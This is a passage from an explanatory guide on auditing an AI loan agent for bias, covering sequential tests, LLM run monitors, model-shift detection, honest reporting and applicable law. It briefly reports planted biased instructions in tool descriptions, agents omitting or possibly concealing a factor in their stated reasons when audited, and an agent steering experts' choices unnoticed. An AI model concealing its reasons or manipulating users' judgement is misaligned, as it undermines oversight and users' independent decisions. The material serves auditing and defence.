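An agent can be outside the tolerance even if there has been no alarm. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that ends when it finds compliance, finds a violation or uses up its query budget. Audits of systems with gaps near the tolerance often used up the budget before reaching a finding. Access to scores as well as decisions reduced the number of queries in some settings, but helped little near the tolerance. Unlike the limit of 20 in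 the betting test, the audit's stopping limits are working thresholds with no exact guarantee.

A lender that watches ten branches at once can apply the Bonferroni correction by raising the alarm when any branch's wealth reaches 200 instead of 20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this with averaging or multiplying the wealth of all the branches and keeping the limit at 20. If every branch has a wealth of 3, only the product raises the alarm, because it is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 while the average is 3. If one branch has 250 and the other nine have 0.5 each, the average is about 25 and raises the alarm, but the product is below 1 and does not.

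Multiplying therefore works better for detecting a weak bias that affects most branches, and averaging works better for a strong bias in a single branch. Bharti and colleagues combine the two so that the test works reasonably well in both situations. Multiplying is safe only if the branches supply independent data, and ten different edits to the same applications would not. A high product also does not show which branch the bias is in.

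### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have begun to use these methods on systems built from language models. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor choose each new case based on earlier results. They tried this on a program that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Across the whole study, some tests reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

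A lender's reviewers could search for failures in the same way, for instance among older applicants who write casually. Because they would choose the worst cases they could find, their results would not measure the agent's average performance. Passing such an audit also shows little if the auditor was poor at finding faults. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, audits with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real fault.

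*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a sequential test within a single run. A second model scores the agent's work after each step. Using past runs with known outcomes, E-valuator estimates how much more likely the sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm once this ratio passes a threshold. On one dataset, stopping flagged runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

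The program has to estimate this ratio from a sample, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than in the betting test. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that it holds only with high probability over the sample. Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms within 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs. The limit applies to each successful run, so 9,800 successful runs could still produce 490 false alarms.

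*E-valuator* predicts whether an agent will fail at its task, which is different from detecting bias. To adapt it, the lender would need past runs in which it knew the agent's decision depended on an improper factor, and it has hardly any. It could produce some by running copies of the agent that were deliberately made biased, but a real bias may look different in the runs.

### When to test again

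A test result describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. These changes call for new tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All the tests, including repeated runs and paraphrases |
| New prompt | All the tests, even if the change looks minor |
| New tools or data | Tests of every factor that the new data could reveal, plus a new frozen environment for replays |
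| New population | Name swaps and group comparisons on a sample of the new applications |

A new population matters even if the agent hasn't changed. If the lender enters a poorer region, for example, more applicants may fall near the agent's cut-off, where even a weak influence can change the decision.

A prompt that passed tests on one model also needs retesting when the model changes. The biased instructions that Wu, Jiang and colleagues planted had little effect on GPT-5.4 in most conditions but a strong effect on Gemini 3. The researchers recommend measuring fairness on held-out data before deployment and checking the origin of every text that reaches an agent as an instruction, including tool descriptions.

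Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) offer a way to detect such changes through the ordinary interface. They send the same prompts to the old and new versions, score each answer for a particular behaviour, and use a small neural network to test whether the two sets of scores differ. In their main experiment, they retrained three small models to remove safety training and tested for changes in toxic language. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

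To watch for bias instead of toxicity, the lender could score each name-swap pair 0 if the man's version did better, 1 if the woman's did, and 0.5 if they matched. It should save the current model's decisions on a large set of pairs now, because that model may no longer be available when someone wants to compare it with a newer one.

After an update, the lender also has to decide whether to reset the gambler's wealth to 1. Keeping the old wealth preserves the 5% limit on the risk of a false alarm, but an alarm may then rest partly on evidence about the previous version. After a reset, an alarm rests only on evidence about the new version, but a new 5% risk begins. With twelve resets in a year, an unbiased agent could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A lender that expects monthly updates can keep the risk for the whole year at or below 5% by raising the alarm when the wealth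 reaches 240 instead of 20.

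## Writing the report so that it claims no more than the evidence

A test of the loan agent produces a table of counts, which someone has to explain to people who never saw the test. The lender's auditor wants to know whether the agent breaks the lender's policy. James, the rejected applicant who suspects that a woman with his finances would have got the loan, wants to know what happened to his own application. Both answers have to come from the same evidence, and the writer can easily turn a true statement about 1,000 files into a false one about James.

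### The parts of a finding

A finding should let a stranger repeat the test and see where the result stops applying. It needs these parts:

1. The edit, word for word.
2. The cases, and how the tester chose them.
3. The model version, prompt, tools and date.
4. The number of pairs, and of runs per version.
5. The size of the effect, with an interval.
6. The effect of a comparable rewording.
7. How often the agent gave the factor as a reason.
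8. Other explanations that the test leaves open.
9. Related factors, products and groups that nobody tested.

The edit comes first because testers change words, and calling the change "gender" is already an interpretation. A first name, a title and a pronoun can each affect the agent differently, so a test measures only an average over the wordings the tester used, as Yang and colleagues point out. The lender changed first names, so its finding should be about first names.

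*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of which publishers AI agents cite, is a good example of how to report an effect. When an agent's memory contained an explicit preference for a publisher, the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations rose by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. The audit restates this as 33 to 39 additional answers in every 100, which is easier to picture. It also reports the one exception, Claude Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers, where the estimate was 12 points and the interval ran from −2 to 26. Any effect there was probably smaller than the average, but the interval does not show that the preference had no effect.

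The tester also has to state which outcome they counted, because an agent that "favoured" a publisher may have cited it more often or placed it higher in the list. In the same audit, the Claude models already cited most of the available sources, so the preference mainly moved the favoured publisher up the list. The share of answers that cited it rose by at most 16 percentage points, while the share that cited it first rose by 10 to 54 points. The GPT models cited fewer sources, so the preference more often determined whether the publisher appeared. For GPT-6 Luna, the share of answers with the preferred right-leaning publisher in the first three citations rose from 8% to 58%.

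A finished report can look sound but depend on choices the reader can't see. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas. The agents reported different, often opposite, conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. Yet 86% of their reports passed a methodological review by AI, and 78% passed one by a majority of human experts. The paper proposes having agents run and log many plausible analyses of the same data, so readers can see how much the conclusion varies. The lender can at least choose its test, exclusions and list of factors before running the agent, and mark any analysis it added later, which matters most when an AI agent writes the audit.

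### A report for the auditor

The lender's report on first names might look like this, with invented details filled in where the earlier example had none:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | On these applications, the agent approved about 35 more files in every 1,000 under a woman's first name than under a man's. |
| Edit | Testers replaced the first name in the application and in every tool result. They used 50 women's and 50 men's names, matched by ethnicity and birth decade. |
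| Cases | A random sample of 1,000 applications for unsecured personal loans, January to June 2026 |
| Agent | Version 4.1 with its standard prompt; September 14–18, 2026; one run per version |
| Approvals | 500 pairs under both names, 60 only under the woman's, 25 only under the man's, 415 under neither |
| Effect | 3.5 percentage points in favour of women's names; 95% interval 1.7 to 5.3; p = 0.00015, against a threshold of 0.00125 for 40 factors |
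| Rewording | A rewording of similar size shifted approvals by 0.2 points (−1.6 to 2.0). The effect of the names was 3.3 points larger (0.8 to 5.8). |
| Stated reasons | In 20 pairs where the name clearly affected approval in new runs, the agent gave gender as a reason in about 4% of 800 explanations, after correction for the judge model's errors. |
| Policy | Section 2 of the lending policy (March 2026) bars the use of sex, and of names as a proxy for it. The result conflicts with this rule. |
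| Left open | The women's names may also suggest a different social class. The interval applies to the names on the list. The test does not identify which applicants the name affected. |
| Not tested | Titles, pronouns, a gender field, mortgages, joint applications, later versions of the agent |

The auditor can see from the threshold that first names were one of 40 factors tested, which makes a small p-value less surprising. The 4% is less certain than it looks because all 800 explanations come from 20 files. In the policy entry, anyone who has the rule can check the claim "conflicts with this rule". "Discriminates" would add a legal conclusion that can't be drawn from the test.

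### A letter for the applicant

James needs fewer numbers, and he needs the ones about his own file first:

> Dear James,
>
> On September 8, 2026, we refused your application for a personal loan of $12,000. An AI program made this decision.
>
> The main reason was that debt payments take up 38% of your income. We checked this by running the program again on your unchanged application, which it approved in 9 of 20 runs. When we lowered the debt payments in a copy to 20% of your income, it approved the copy in 19 of 20 runs.
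>
> You asked whether the program would have approved a woman with the same finances. We ran another copy 20 times with a woman's first name, and the program approved it 14 times. A difference between 9 and 14 can easily arise by chance, so we do not know whether your name affected the decision.
>
> In a wider test, the program approved about 35 more applications in every 1,000 under a woman's name than under a man's. We are looking into the cause. That test does not show what happened in your case.
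>
> Because the program approved your application in some runs and rejected it in others, an underwriter who has not seen the program's decision will review your application and write to you by October 2.

The most useful fact in this letter, which is unrelated to gender, is that the agent approved James's unchanged file in 9 of 20 runs. Its true approval rate on that file is therefore probably between 23% and 68%, and chance played a large part in the refusal, which is enough to justify a human review. The statement about debts is also well supported, since a gap between 9 and 19 approvals would arise by chance only about once in 800 such tests.

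The lender's letter should mention the wider test, even though James could take it as proof that he was refused the loan because of his name. He asked specifically about his name, and if the letter said only "we do not know", he might reasonably assume that the lender had no evidence of a problem.

### Overclaims and what the evidence supports

The table sets some common overclaims beside sentences that a test could support. The figures in the first row are invented.

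| Overclaim | Supported sentence |
|---|---|
| "The agent is racist." | "In 1,000 pairs of applications, the agent approved 28 fewer under names typical of Black Americans than under names typical of White Americans (95% interval 10 to 46)." |
| "You were rejected because of your name." | "The agent approved your file in 9 of 20 runs under your name and in 14 of 20 under a woman's. These are too few runs to tell whether the name mattered." |
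| "No bias was found." | "Changing the first name changed none of 300 decisions. On similar files, it could still change up to about 1%. We tested no other factor." |
| "The agent hid its reasons." | "The name affected these decisions, but the agent gave gender as a reason in about 4% of its explanations." |

"Racist" suggests an attitude and a general trait, but the test measured only one kind of decision with one list of names. The supported sentence gives the direction and size of the difference, which a regulator or a rejected applicant can use.

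The word "hid" implies intent. Arcuschin and colleagues treat written reasoning as an output to monitor, without assuming that it records the model's internal computation. They point out that an omission undermines oversight whether or not it was deliberate. To claim concealment, the lender would need further evidence, such as the agent giving gender as a reason less often when its prompt mentions an audit.

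A report can also claim too little. "The agent may show some sensitivity to names" understates a 3.5-point effect with an interval well above zero. The uncertainty belongs in the interval and the list of open explanations, where readers can see its size and causes.

### What an average leaves unknown about one person

In the wider test, the agent rejected 475 files under men's names and approved 60 of them (12.6%) when the name was changed to a woman's. Telling James that there is a 12.6% chance that his name cost him the loan would overstate the evidence, because the agent also approved 41 of the 475 after a rewording that kept the man's name. The woman's name produced only about 19 more approvals than the rewording did, which is 4% of the rejected files, with a margin of error about as large. The test can't show which files those were, so the name may make a large difference to James's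 file or none.

Rerunning James's file gives evidence about that file, but 20 runs of each version were too few. If the lender ran each version 100 times and the agent approved 45 under his name and 70 under a woman's, the interval for the difference would be 12 to 38 percentage points. The lender could then write that a woman's name raises the chance of approval on this file. The lender should test several women's names, because a result from one might apply only to that name.

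Even that would not fully justify "because of your name". Suppose the true approval rates are exactly 45% under James's name and 70% under a woman's name. In 100 runs under James's name, the agent rejects the file 55 times. If switching to the woman's name never turned an approval into a rejection, it would turn 25 of those 55 rejections (45%) into approvals. If it did turn some approvals into rejections, it would have to reverse more of the 55 to reach 70 approvals, possibly all of them. The chance that James's name decided his rejection is therefore between 45% and 100%. More reruns can't narrow this range, because each run makes new random choices. The lender should report the two approval rates. If its policy forbids any influence of the name, a clear difference between them is a breach, whatever decided the original run.

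### When a test finds nothing

Suppose another agent makes the same decision on both versions in all 300 pairs. If the true flip rate is r, the probability of seeing no flips is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. A flip rate of up to 1% is therefore compatible with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer, so the limit for 3,000 pairs without a flip is about 0.1%. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, 1% is 100 decisions.

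This limit applies only to the edit the lender made and to files like those in the test, which may include few borderline applicants.

More often, a test produces flips in both directions and no significant difference between them. To claim that any effect is negligible, the lender must first decide how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 1 percentage point and 8.5% of pairs flip, the lender needs about 9,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the true effect is zero.

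An explanation system should give each factor one of four labels: effect found, effect ruled out above a stated size, undecided, or not tested. Without the last label, a reader can't tell a factor that passed testing from one that nobody tested.

### Who decides that a factor is improper

People disagree about whether an explanation system should call a factor improper or only report that it shifts the decision. The testing methods of Arcuschin and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues only report the shift, because the same factor can be relevant in one task and improper in another. A patient's sex, for example, is relevant to many diagnoses. Another reason to report only the shift is that, if the explanation system is built on a language model, that model's own biases would affect its judgement of what is improper.

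The opposing argument is that readers can mistake a number without comment for approval. An applicant who reads only "3.5 points" may not know whether that is normal, harmless or illegal, and the lender knows far more about this than the applicant. A report without judgements is also less neutral than it appears. Someone chose to test names rather than, say, income because they thought an effect of names might be wrong.

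A middle course is to apply the lender's declared policy, as in the auditor's report above. The system measures the shift, quotes the relevant rule and states whether the two conflict. A reader can then accept either the measurement or the rule while disputing the other.

One weakness of this course is that the lender writes its own rules. A lender that dislikes a result could drop names from its list of proxies and run the report again. The report should therefore include the policy's date and version, and show shifts that no rule covers as prominently as the others. It should never present "permitted by the policy" as "lawful", since a policy may allow something that the law forbids. With these safeguards, the middle course seems better than either alternative, because it gives the applicant a judgement without leaving it to a language model.

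### How readers respond to explanations

Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice an unfair decision. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl showed people short biographies and an AI's prediction of each person's occupation, with the words that had influenced the prediction highlighted. When the highlighted words were obviously linked to gender, people overrode more of the predictions that matched gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, people tended to leave stereotyped mistakes uncorrected. The explanations didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones in either case.

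Goyal, Baumler and colleagues found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024) that explanations helped people detect bias based directly on a protected trait, but not bias that worked through a proxy. Explanations also tended to make people agree more with the biased model. Telling people about the bias and the link between the proxy and the trait helped with proxy bias. So if formal tone affects loan decisions, an underwriter may see nothing wrong with that unless the report mentions that tone is related to schooling and first language.

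In an experiment from October 2026, an agent strongly influenced even professionals. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. Participants estimated the benefit of an advice programme for farms and recommended whether to expand or end it. This involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was to argue honestly for that option, and participants did not know that it had been assigned.

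Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would match it half the time by chance, so the coin flip shifted the choice by 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. According to the news agency Mediafax, participants who had already expressed a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them.

Their explanations of their choices left much of this out. When asked to justify the choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People's stated reasons can therefore omit an influence, just as a language model's can. An underwriter's note that they "independently agreed" with the loan agent is weak evidence that their judgment was independent.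 Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) contrasts the result with the usual assumption that experts who use agents still make the decisions that matter.

The 86% figure needs the same care as any other finding. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their judgement. That is fair, because both options were defensible and choosing the agent's was not in itself a mistake. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 participants made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of 11 analysts who had chosen to work without an agent, though those 11 had less experience on average. It also says that the study covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that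 the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The evidence about the final recommendation is less clear. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when it favoured the other option. In the main analysis, the agent's preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points (p = 0.069 in a one-sided test, or about 0.14 in the more usual two-sided test). This result does not show that the agent had no influence. In an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Participants may have reached their own conclusions from figures that the agent's choice of methods had already shaped.

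These results support hiding the loan agent's decision from the underwriter who reviews James's application. The researchers also propose asking specialists for their view before the agent gives a recommendation, and showing them arguments for both options. Asking first may not be enough, since many participants switched sides after giving their view, but it leaves a record of the switch.

An early guess in a report can do harm. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say "I don't know". When an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions, they said this much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. A report that suggests a likely cause and then calls it unproven could have a similar effect, so a report that says "we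 do not know" should not add a guess.

Reader satisfaction is a poor way to choose between versions of a report, because readers may prefer the version that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, 31 of 95 participants said they chose their favourite advisor partly because it agreed with their own thinking, values or choices. A lender would learn more by giving the letter to people outside the project and asking whether James's name caused his rejection. Nobody knows whether it did, so if many of them answer "yes" or "no", the letter needs rewriting.

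### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. The lender gives James this kind of explanation when it tells him about the runs with lower debts. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

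Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in certain harmful decisions, and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness. This article was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has since revised the dates for high-risk systems, so a lender should check which date now applies to its product.

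In the United States, a creditor that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. This adverse-action notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The creditor cannot give as a reason only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards. The regulation's official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. Copying the agent's stated reasons into the notice is therefore risky, because they may not have affected the decision. If lowering James's debts had left his approval rate at 9 in 20, the lender would have had to look for another reason before sending the notice.
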